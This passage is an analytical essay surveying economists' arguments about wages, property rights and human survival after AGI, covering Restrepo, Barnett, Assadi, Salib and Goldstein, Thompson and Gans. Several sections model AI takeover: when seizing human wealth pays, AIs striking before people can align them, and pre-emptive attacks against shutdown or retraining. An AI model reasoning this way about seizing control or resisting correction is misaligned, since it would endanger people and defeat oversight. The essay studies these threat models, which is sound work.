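His proof is a thought experiment in which 1 per cent of the workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to a zone without AGI and work exactly as people did before. The model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that 1 per cent of the inputs gives 1 per cent of the output. The zone therefore produces 1 per cent of what the old economy did, all of which used to be wages. The economy outside loses what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their present wages. If the zone produced more than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can with its resources, so present wages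 must be at least as high as the old ones.

The result covers the total, not each worker's wage. In the economy of ten people, someone who could do only the first task would earn 0.25 after AGI, half the old wage.

It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need fields and electricity too. If these are scarce, the zone has to take them from an economy that could do more with them, and the proof no longer works, as Restrepo acknowledges. Suppose output is the square root of the product of labour and land, with 100 workers on 100 acres. Output is 100, of which workers and landowners each get 50. Now add AI that does the work of 9,900 more people. Output rises to 1,000, but the original workers' total wages fall from 50 to 5, while rent rises from 50 to 500.

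Restrepo replies that he expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the fall in wages. Even if it did not, he argues, the total of wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. In the example, this total rises from 100 to 505, but landowners take all of the gain. A worker without land gets a tenth of the old wage, and so would everyone if AI systems took the land.

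### Objections from other economists

In *Discussion*, a response to the chapter at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the model but question most of its assumptions. They note that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. Moving from today's economy to AGI could lower wages even if moving from no automation to AGI would raise them. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson (one of the three) which found that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

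Restrepo's own account of the transition gives this objection some support. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, AI takes over each worker's easiest tasks first and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, wages rise and fall abruptly. A worker with a skill that computers still lack earns a premium for its scarcity. As soon as computers gain the skill, the premium disappears and the wage drops to A × CEU. Smith mentions a similar result in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where wages fall a long way, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task. High wages in the years before AGI would therefore be poor evidence about wages after it.

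The three economists also doubt that constant returns would hold. A shortage of rare earth minerals or other materials that work can't produce might limit growth. Restrepo's formula covers both what the economy can make and what people want, which changes as they get richer. They spend more on health care, education and entertainment, have enough of some goods, and value others only because their neighbours don't have them.

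For some work, α may not exist. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch because they are human. They think this has little effect on Restrepo's conclusions about growth, since the economy could grow without automating sport. It affects his conclusions about wages more, because the cost of a substitute is what caps pay, and here nobody would accept a substitute. *What will remain for people to do* calls these "preference limits" and counts them as a reason, separate from comparative advantage, to expect paid human work in a world with AGI. Such jobs need customers who want a person to do the work and have money to pay for it. After a takeover, people might have no money, and a misaligned AI might not care who did the work.

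Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. If neither chips nor software keep improving quickly, more compute will cost proportionately more, and at some point building it may not be profitable. The three also cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In Restrepo's model, slower growth in compute would leave more tasks to people for longer, but it would also hold back total wages, which rise as compute grows. Still, the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, long after improvement in ordinary processors had slowed. Heavy spending has been compensating for that slowdown, and nobody knows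 how long the spending can continue.

### Who would collect the price

Restrepo assumes competitive markets in which people own their labour and employers pay them what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that these conditions might fail even without a takeover, if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. After a takeover, there would be no basis for assuming them. Human work could still be worth up to A × CEU to the AI, because compute would still be scarce. But today workers receive what their work is worth only because another employer would hire them if theirs paid less. With no rival employer, an AI that controlled everything could pay less or force people to work for nothing. People could retreat to a zone without AGI only if the AI let them have the land.

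The model also takes the number of people as given and does not subtract the food, space and energy they use, so A × CEU is a gross figure. A person could save an AI a lot of compute and still have negative value to it. The model also omits the tools and materials that people work with. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that nobody would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drivers crashed less often. One reader replied that AIs would be so busy with fusion research and new medicines that people would have to settle for the human driver. Whether they would depends on how much the van and its cargo are worth compared with the compute needed to drive it.

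Grace makes the best case that a much stronger party might still bargain with a weaker one. She thinks only the lack of a common language keeps people from trading with ants. If people could offer the ants in a house a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, and warn them that they would be killed if they stayed, both sides would benefit and nobody would need to buy poison. Such a deal requires no advanced ideas, so she doubts that an AI would find people too simple to bargain with. She adds that an AI might become very powerful before it could do everything people do, which would leave them some niche uses for a while. Even people with no useful skills could offer to get out of the AI's way.

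Critics answered that people can communicate with many animals, some of which understand exchange, and still don't pay them. The film dog Lassie was given biscuits, however much money she earned for her trainer. People bred wolves into dogs that want to please rather than hiring them, and used horses when the Syrian wild ass proved hard to manage. A chimpanzee can learn a great deal, but one critic could think of no service it might sell that would cover the $20,000 or more a year it costs to keep.

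Grace's defenders pointed out that owners give dogs treats for not barking at the doorbell, and would gladly reward a dog for not eating things that make it ill if they could explain the offer. One suggested that the first wolves to live near people may have struck a fair bargain, getting more food and losing little freedom. Another commenter replied that people were weaker then, and that the bargain did not last once they grew stronger.

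Grace seems right that weakness alone doesn't make trade pointless. But the animals show that a weaker side that is useful and can communicate may still earn no wage if the stronger side can own it. A carthorse's work had a market price for centuries, but the horse's owner was the one who got paid.

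## The case that people could live on what they own

People who can't sell their work can still collect rent, dividends and interest, and some writers think much of humanity could live this way once AI does all the work. Matthew Barnett, whose wage model Tabarrok answered, expects people to start with a great deal of capital and to keep it, along with the state benefits the law already gives them. Like Hanson, he describes this as a comfortable retirement. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi goes further and supposes that nobody wants human labour at all. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He imagines people owning land, bonds and shares, including shares in the firms that supply AI with chips and data, but not the AIs, which earn wages and hold property themselves.

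As with wages, even a tiny share of a much richer economy could be a good income. But people who owned nothing would get none of it and would need public transfers, which require more of AIs than respecting property. Landlords only need AIs not to take their land, while people on benefits need a government that can tax AIs. An AI could object that the tax violates the same property rights that protect landlords.

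A reader of Barnett's argued that AIs would face the same difficulty. If they came to own more than 95 per cent of all capital within a few years but had no vote, they would have good reason to fear that human governments would tax it away or confiscate it. Giving them votes would mean abandoning the rule of one person, one vote.

### Growing rich or taking over

Barnett considers an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It could try to seize everything, or it could work, invest and buy paperclips. Even if the AI could win a war, it might not start one, because war uses up resources and might fail, and its plans might be discovered early if it needs allies. The AI has to compare what it would have after a takeover with what it could get within the law. Barnett adds that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise can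 also shrink, because people too weak to resist the AI are also too weak to threaten it.

One can check this with a simple rule. Count all the wealth in the world as 1, and let h be the share that people own, so that the AI, or a group of AIs acting together, owns 1 − h. An attempt at takeover succeeds with probability p and destroys a fraction c of everything. If it fails, the AI loses all it has. Takeover then pays if

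p(1 − c) > 1 − h,

or, put the other way round, if people's share is larger than the expected loss, 1 − p(1 − c). The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | People's share | Chance of success | Wealth destroyed | Expected loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 30% | 40% | 82% | Staying lawful |
| Middle | 40% | 80% | 20% | 36% | Takeover |
| Late, some risk left | 1% | 99% | 1% | 2% | Staying lawful |
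| Late, almost no risk | 1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | Takeover |

Barnett is right that the benefit of a takeover can shrink, but it shrinks because the AI already owns nearly everything, not because takeover has become easier. Human weakness removes one motive for attack, the wish to be rid of a rival, but people's land and power stations remain just as useful to whoever takes them. Even the rivalry might remain, as another reader pointed out, because people could still build a new AI with different goals. The same reader thought that a war that set an AI back fifty years might hardly matter to it if it could build Dyson spheres.

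In the last two rows of the table, people own the same 1 per cent and the AI is almost certain to win, yet the better choice differs. So the comparison alone doesn't show that compromise wins in the end. That happens only if the cost of conflict falls more slowly than people's share of wealth. The middle row is a problem for anyone hoping to live on property, because the AI has become strong while people still own a lot, and the more they own, the more it would gain by robbing them.

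### Many AIs instead of one

Barnett also doubts that any single AI would be in a position to take over. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies are all unevenly spread, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He expects AIs to be similar, with many competing systems, each of which would have to beat all the others as well as people. A reader suggested also comparing biological species, which looks much worse for his argument because humans dominate the rest.

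AIs might also act as one, either because copies of a model share its goals or because separate AIs merge into a single agent that pursues a mixture of their goals. Barnett replies that companies train different models and adapt them differently, and that even exact copies might each pursue their own interests. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, which would give people time to notice and pull back. Critics respond that people noticed climate change long ago and still find it hard to stop.

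The objection Barnett took most seriously concerns speed. A misaligned AI with a large advantage might expect to lose it soon, because people would be using other AIs to learn how to build obedient ones, so it would have a reason to strike at once. Barnett rejected the idea that misaligned AIs would all side with each other, but he agreed that handing over a great deal of power peacefully within a few years is a real problem. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at perhaps 10 per cent over the next fifty years. He thought it might be much higher in the very long run, but he would leave that problem to smarter descendants.

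Even if no AI could seize the world alone, a large group of them could still vote to take what people own and divide it. Barnett answers that AIs also become obsolete as better models replace them, so they would not want a custom of robbing the obsolete. One critic called this naive, because a single thief barely weakens a custom of respecting property and so has little reason to hold back. Barnett replied that ordinary laws deal with lone thieves, and that his argument was about open, collective decisions, such as a law confiscating the savings of everyone over ninety. Assadi has worked out this part of the case in the most detail.

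### Property as a convention

The property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi grants that affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but thinks the main reason is that every other owner would fear losing their property too. People would work and invest less if they might lose the proceeds, so there would be less to buy, even for those who kept their property.

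This makes property a convention, like driving on the left. Drivers keep left because other drivers do, whether or not they like or trade with each other. Owners likewise respect other people's property because doing so keeps their own safe. So even if human owners were weak, useless as workers and of no interest to AIs, AIs would still have a reason to leave their property alone. The argument also doesn't require AIs to share human instincts. Assadi observes that hunter-gatherers have little private property and sometimes kill a skilled hunter who won't share his meat, so respect for property can't come from human nature alone.

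To show the damage that breaking the convention can do, he points to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. The seizures also targeted nearly every kind of owner, whereas AIs deciding whether to rob people would be considering something much narrower, closer to the Alaskan case, which has never happened.

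Assadi says his argument holds only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another convention. Suppose people own 10 per cent of everything and AIs own the rest. If the AIs adopted a rule that only AIs may own property, they would gain that 10 per cent. If the change also created a risk that an AI would later lose everything in the same way, it would be worth making only if that risk were below 10 per cent. If people owned 1 per cent, a risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs, so here too people are safer when they own a smaller share.

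Assadi considers three rival conventions. Under one, a single superintelligence owns everything. He concedes that his argument fails here, since that AI would have no other owners to alarm. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because it would take a runaway process in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Progress could accelerate like this if software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles. Based on recent data, he gives that condition about an even chance, but he puts the chance of a runaway at only 5 to 10 per cent because the supply of chips and outside data would be fixed while it happened. He instead expects AIs to gain ground slowly, working alongside people for a long time and coming to depend on the existing property system. Part of his evidence is that models around the end of 2025 could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book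 a flight, though such gaps may not last.

Another possible rule would protect only those who can coordinate at a superhuman level. If AIs could make perfect agreements, they would not need property to keep the peace. Assadi doubts that they could. Even fully rational parties fail to agree when they hide information from each other or can't bind their future selves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a flaw in it. A gap in sophistication also doesn't lead to robbery by itself. Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach could probably never master, and it leaves his cart alone. But he and Amazon both answer to courts that neither of them runs, whereas after a takeover AIs would run the courts.

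The last alternative is a rule that protects AIs because they are AIs. Assadi asks why the division would be between AIs and people rather than between mixed groups of both, or between rival groups of AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights is the most likely way to create that division, because it would give them all the same grievance. Slave revolts have ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. He therefore proposes eventually giving AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property. He thinks this makes sense only for AIs that keep the same goals from one situation to the next, which the models of early 2026 did not.

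### Who would be next

Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on this argument in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, from February 2026. His main objection was that AIs could clearly distinguish those who produce something from those who don't, so an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to feel threatened when people lost their property.

Assadi answered that even useful AIs eventually become obsolete. He imagined three grades of AI above people, with the weakest grade watching the other two strip people of their wealth. The weakest AIs would expect to become obsolete one day and live on their savings, so a rule that only workers may own things would ruin them too. This is a good reply as long as AI keeps improving and older models can't upgrade themselves. Filan thought it plausible that at some point the best AIs would no longer have to fear being surpassed by better ones.

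Assadi suggested that a strike by weaker AIs might protect people in that case. If the best AIs did 60 per cent of the work and robbed people, the weaker AIs that did the rest might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, an option no human conqueror ever had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first, which is easier than ruining land, and that there would always be demand for some small, cheap models to do simple work. People's safety would then depend on the outcome of a dispute between two groups of AIs, and neither man claimed to know what that would be.

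They also discussed why most people still eat pork, even though people today might worry that a habit of killing weaker creatures sets a bad example for future AIs. Assadi said that animals don't respect each other's lives, so there is no shared rule to preserve. He added that most people have never thought about the example they are setting, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming. He admitted that the argument gave him some reason to become a vegetarian again.

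Filan also worried that one seizure could set off others. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting one, and that after one attempt the rest would have less reason to hold back. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

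Assadi's own examples suggest that a property system can survive the robbery of one group. He says that when Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and took the Cherokees' land, other tribes stopped trusting American promises. He doesn't claim that settlers began to doubt their own land titles. His proposal would also take AIs away from the companies that own them. He compares this to the end of slavery, when people could no longer own slaves but kept their other property. Owners seem able to tell one class of property from another, and AIs might likewise treat human property as separate from their own.

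Partial seizure is even harder for the argument to rule out. Thomas Jefferson planned to teach the Cherokees modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then to press them into selling the rest. Assadi thinks that plan was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He accepts that people might one day get less than they were owed, especially if they denied AIs all rights and a war followed. A pensioner with a fortune could lose part of it and live on the rest, but people who started with little might not survive such a loss.

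He put the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, but they imply that property rights would remove about half the danger. Most of the remaining risk comes from the case he can't answer, in which a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

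### What the law says in 2026

In 2026 no property system lets an AI own anything, so no AI has a stake in one. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI system has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. The company that owns it may copy, change, restrict or delete it, and the state will enforce the company's decision against anyone who interferes. They add that a bargain between a person and an AI is at best unenforceable, and is illegal if it goes against the wishes of the company that owns the AI.

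Nearly every legal system already gives such rights to one kind of non-human, the corporation, which can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the same rights, but they think political rights, such as a vote, are probably unnecessary.

Companies would have less reason to build AIs that kept their own wages, so Filan asked whether the idea was really a way of pausing AI development. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs to want to repay the cost of creating them, or that the law could give the company a share of an AI's earnings. He counts this as an advantage, because only a firm that had learned to align its AIs would get its money back. Filan objected that such a firm could make its AIs safe without giving them rights. Assadi agreed that it could if alignment were certain to last, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations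 and wants people's property to be secure before that happens.

### A dilemma and a way out of it

Salib and Goldstein's game has two players, people and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack by people. The middle column of the table gives the payoffs under present law. The last column uses invented figures to show how trade could change them if peaceful exchange lasts ten years and adds 300 a year to each side's total.

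| | Present law | With rights and ten years of trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 6,000 each |

The payoffs under present law form a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking gets a side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

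A ban on deleting AIs might be a simpler remedy, but the peace it brought would be fragile. In Salib and Goldstein's version, people can still make AIs work for them but have to treat them somewhat better, so an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war worth 1,000, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep AIs obedient. They would keep at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving AIs alone, and AIs left alone would attack. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, since every gain for AIs is a loss for people.

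Trade is different because it adds to the total. Once peace is worth 6,000, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. An AI with savings also has something to lose, so fines and damages begin to deter it. With the figures in the table, though, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Rights would make peace stable once both sides expected it, but would not create that expectation.

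The result also depends on how much people have to offer. If each year of trade added only 10 instead of 300, it would take two hundred years for peace to match the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their claims to AIs of "moderate power", for which a war with people would be risky. They concede that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and run no risk in attacking them. They hope comparative advantage will delay that point, but it doesn't guarantee gains of any particular size.

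Assadi calls this the main difference between the two proposals, since his own doesn't need AIs to buy anything people make. But the proposals differ less than he suggests, because in Salib and Goldstein's cancer-cure bargain people trade computing power, which they own, rather than their labour. People with no useful skills could keep making that kind of trade as long as they had computers to rent out, though an AI that could take the computers without risk wouldn't need to rent them.

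## The case that an AI able to take everything would still leave some

Assadi concedes that his argument for property fails if a single superintelligence owns everything. Henry Thompson, the economist who modelled an AI that needs zinc, thinks even this AI would probably leave people something. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended his paper as a rare serious model of AI doom, although Thompson's conclusion is fairly hopeful. He removes people's defences from his model one at a time and asks each time whether the AI would still leave them something.

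### Punishment

Thompson starts with the zinc game, in which the AI buys zinc only if it believes that people would punish a theft. If people would lose 50 from the theft and 20 from cutting the AI's power, they would cut the power, so the AI buys. If cutting the power would also black out hospitals, raising that loss to 80, they would put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

The argument assumes only that the AI will pursue its goals in whichever way uses the fewest resources, even if it shares no human values. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. The same reasoning applies to an AI that pollutes people's air or water instead of taking their zinc.

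### Moving to a rival

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control their own territory. People can't punish the local AI, because it could evade or undo any penalty, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents who are free to leave. The local AI can then either steal everything or skim, which means taking as much as it can without making people leave.

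If it steals, it gets S this year and only s in each later year, because people have left with part of what they used to produce. If it skims, it gets T every year. Let δ be the value it puts today on one unit of income a year from now, so that a δ of 0.9 means a patient AI and 0.2 an impatient one. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI skims if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

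If the AI could steal 60 this year and 10 a year afterwards, or skim 30 every year, it would skim as long as its discount factor δ was at least 0.6. It would never pay for the zinc, since both kinds of theft are cheaper than buying. So in this version of the model, people survive without trade because the AI limits how much it steals each year.

This protection depends on people being able to leave. In *Trading with Bandits*, the economist Leeson (2007) points out that refusing to deal with a stronger party works when the weaker side can move and the stronger one can't. If it's the other way round, the stronger side turns up and takes what it wants. People can move, but their fields, mines and power stations can't, while software can run wherever there are computers. Thompson lets his local AI trade, steal or skim, but not close the border, which ought to be easy for an AI that can take anything.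 The rival also has to want the newcomers. Thompson suggests that it might take less because it needs less zinc, is kinder or is better at stealing, but he doesn't consider a rival that has no use for people.

### A ruler who taxes

For the case where people have nowhere to go, because the AIs collude or one is far stronger than the rest, Thompson turns to a theory of dictatorship. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but used his army to suppress other bandits. Most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to bandits who robbed people and moved on. Olson argues that a bandit who settles down and is the only one stealing from people gets more by taking part of what they produce every year than by taking everything once. Because he gets a share of anything more they produce, he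 also has a reason to forbid murder, keep order and even pay for public works. Olson calls this stake an "encompassing interest" and compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

An invented example shows how much such a ruler would take. Suppose people produce less the more they expect to lose, so that output is 100(1 − t) when the AI takes a share t of it.

| Share taken | Output | AI's income | Left for people |
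|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's steady income is highest, at 25 a year, when it takes half. It could instead let people produce 50 and then seize all of it. If they produced nothing afterwards, the AI would get 50 once instead of 25 every year. By the same formula as before, it gains from this only if it values income next year at less than half as much as the same income this year. If people still produced enough after the seizure for the AI to take 10 a year, it would have to be more patient to hold back, with a δ of at least 0.625.

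Half of output might not be enough for people to live on. If they needed 30 to survive and the AI took half of the 50 they produced, they would be 5 short. But if the AI lowered its share to about 45 per cent, they would produce about 55 and keep the 30 they need, while the AI's income would fall only from 25 to about 24.8. So a ruler who needs living workers would give up very little to keep them alive. This argument applies only to people who produce something, or who will one day. Olson's bandit forbids murder because each of his victims pays him tax, and under the theory he has no reason to feed someone too old or too ill to work.

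An AI might take less than half if it had other income that depended on human output. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority that also earns market income takes less than an autocrat would, and that it takes nothing for itself if its share of market income is large enough. In the example, if every unit people produced also added 0.2 to the AI's other income, its best rate would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. But if every unit reduced that income by 0.2, because people were using electricity that the AI's factories needed, its best rate would rise to 60 per cent.

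### How patient would it be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies ahead. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns against this. If such an AI became powerful anyway, he argues, it would plunder people instead of taxing them as a patient AI would.

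Even a ruler who expects to live a long time can be impatient, though. Olson explains that a ruler who is worried about surviving the next year gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of losing control within a year would value next year's income at no more than 0.4 of this year's, and in the example it would seize everything. Investment has a similar effect. If the AI could double its capital every year, a unit now would be worth two next year, so its δ would be 0.5, the point at which seizing everything becomes as good as taxing. An AI that had just taken over might well have rivals to fear and factories to build, so it would probably be least patient at the start, when people still had property to take.

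Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power to get more out of people. It could announce a fixed tax rate, a maximum share or a fair procedure before it took anything, and people would produce more if they believed it. Olson doubts that anyone can fully trust a promise like this. An absolute ruler has no independent judge above him, so nobody can make him keep his word. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property. Part of the trouble is that human rulers die and leave the succession in doubt, which an AI might avoid. But it would still be free to break its word whenever that became profitable, and people would produce less from the start if they expected this.

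Thompson accepts that an AI with this much control might enslave people. He thinks the same reasoning would apply to a patient slave-owner, who would provide food, health care and schooling as far as they raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. People would lose their wages and property but stay alive, because their work would be valuable to someone else.

### Payment in advance

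Thompson's hardest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future tax income to protect, so it will steal any large stock it finds. People can avoid building up such a stock by producing only what they need to live on, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first.

Suppose the AI gets 20 from a completed trade and 10 from ignoring people and doing something else. It has to wait for the zinc, so it will pay in advance if it values income at delivery at least half as much as income today. People deliver the zinc because they will lose what little they have if they don't. Thompson says people are worse off here than under an AI that taxes them. The payoffs he assigns suggest otherwise, if they are comparable between the two cases, because people who are paid in advance do as well as they would in ordinary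 trade.

He takes this case from Leeson's study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax to sell to Europeans on the coast. They were often stronger than the villages that supplied them, and they controlled the supply of guns. Leeson used the reports of about twenty European travellers to work out how the villages avoided being plundered. The villages kept small stocks and asked for payment in advance, mostly in goods they used up quickly, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, so that a caravan could not return and take the payment back. Traders sometimes waited years for the ivory or rubber they were owed, and until they received it they had a reason to keep their debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. By the end of the century, exports from the remote interior through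 Angola alone were worth nearly four million dollars a year.

Nobody could steal the rubber beforehand because it was still in the forest, and the caravans relied on villagers to collect it. But raiders could seize people to sell as slaves, because a village's people were already there before any buyer paid. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export. Mentions become common after Portugal banned the slave trade from Angola in 1836 and slavery in 1858. Villages whose wealth was mainly in slaves and livestock stayed vulnerable. They charged visiting traders a tribute, which helped make up for their losses to other caravans but didn't prevent them.

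This history supports Thompson's claim that the weak can sometimes trade with people who could rob them. It also suggests what an AI could take. Future work is like the rubber, because people can refuse to do it. Land, power stations and the metal in buildings are more like the slaves and cattle, because they exist whether or not people work. Refusing to work would protect people only from an AI that wanted their work more than it wanted these things, and that couldn't force them to do it.

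### Would it want what people make?

Thompson argues that an AI will stop short of taking everything if any one of three protections is strong enough: people can punish it, they can leave for a rival, or it cares enough about the future to tax them or pay them in advance. But a takeover by a single AI, the case people worry about most, removes the first two, so only the AI's concern for the future is left to protect people.

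Patience protects people only if the AI gets less each year after a seizure than it would have got by taxing them, so that s is smaller than T. Thompson's ranking of payoffs assumes this, because in his model people produce less after being robbed, and the AI's later income comes from what they still produce. But if the AI could get more than the tax by using the same land and energy without people, s would be larger than T. With T at 25, S at 50 and s at 30, for example, the formula requires a δ of at least 1.25. Since δ can't be more than 1, no AI would be patient enough to leave people anything.

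Replacing people would mean a loss at first, but as with Sotala and Yampolskiy's better trading partner, a patient AI would be more willing to accept it. So patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, would endanger them in this one, and his warning about short-sighted AIs would be wrong for an AI that could do better without people.

Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue, in a footnote, that an AI would value human output. He expects the AI to leave the zinc to people and save its processing power for work such as interstellar engineering. Like Smith's example of the doctor, this is a reason to save scarce compute, but it doesn't show that people are the best use of the land and electricity they need. Olson's theory has a similar limit. He notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to conquer other tribes or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond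 their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Similarly, a rancher keeps cattle only as long as they are the best use of the pasture.

Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people might pay it to stop. If its pollution cost people 1,000 and stopping would cost the AI 100, both would gain from any payment between those amounts. He adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. But they can pay only with something the AI wants and can't simply take, and a self-sufficient AI might want nothing they could offer.

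His results are therefore most convincing for a period when an AI is strong enough to ignore governments but still depends on human workers, for instance because it has few robots. During that time it would lose a lot by killing people, and the tax example reasonably explains why it would leave them enough to live on. The model doesn't cover how long this period would last, and an AI that taxed people could spend the proceeds on machines to replace them.

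### An AI that fears its own helpers

Thompson also cites a reason why an AI might hold back before it is strong enough to take anything. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example Bostrom made famous. Gans puts it in what economists call a jungle economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If the AI is the strongest and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them.

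But the AI would start with no power to take anything, so it would have to acquire some. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that the way to gain power is to switch on one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with this specialist as people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want resources for its own goal, so it would take them and no paperclips would get made. A paperclip AI clever enough to foresee this would never switch the specialist on. It could safely use AIs that only did research, since they would have no power to take its resources. Gans concludes that such an AI would stay too weak to steal and would have to get everything by voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off for its existence.

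Gans argues that the AI might not solve this by giving the specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. The specialist could never be quite certain that it had gathered enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it might keep gathering power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This makes the problem hard for an AI, but a superintelligence might still be much better than people at designing a helper it could trust. It might also use copies of itself. Gans's definition of a control problem requires the maker and the new AI to want different things, and two copies that both cared only about the total number of paperclips would want the same thing.

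*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* does not rule out an AI that can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Such an AI would need no specialist, so Gans accepts that the danger would return. He writes that AI researchers should concentrate on finding out whether an AI could change itself in this way.

Gans's argument also covers only AIs whose goal is something other than power. He made this point himself in a VoxEU column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, where he wrote that the greater risk was "an old-fashioned one", that someone would build an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it would succeed.

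## Whether a wage would cover the cost of staying alive

Optimists and pessimists can agree that human work would keep some price, but they disagree about whether that price would buy enough food. An AI that taxed people, as Thompson imagines, would have to leave them enough to eat if it wanted more tax next year. An employer in a competitive market has no such reason to keep workers fed. It pays them what they add to output, even if a day's wage buys only half a day's food.

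*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) gives a simple model of how wages could fall below what people need to survive. Barnett also expects people to live comfortably on their capital, so he isn't predicting mass starvation.

### More workers on the same land

In Barnett's model, an economy's output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Land stands for everything that people need but can't make more of by investing. Each AGI counts as an extra worker and adds to L.

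The wage here equals labour's marginal product, which is a × Y/L. Barnett gives no values for the exponents. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, workers get 60 per cent of all income, the owners of capital 30 per cent and landowners 10 per cent.

| What changes | Output | Wage | Rent of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour grows a thousandfold | 63 times as high | 6% of its old level | 63 times as high |
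| Labour and capital both grow a thousandfold | 500 times | 50% | 500 times |
| The same, and technology doubles | 1,000 times | 100% | 1,000 times |

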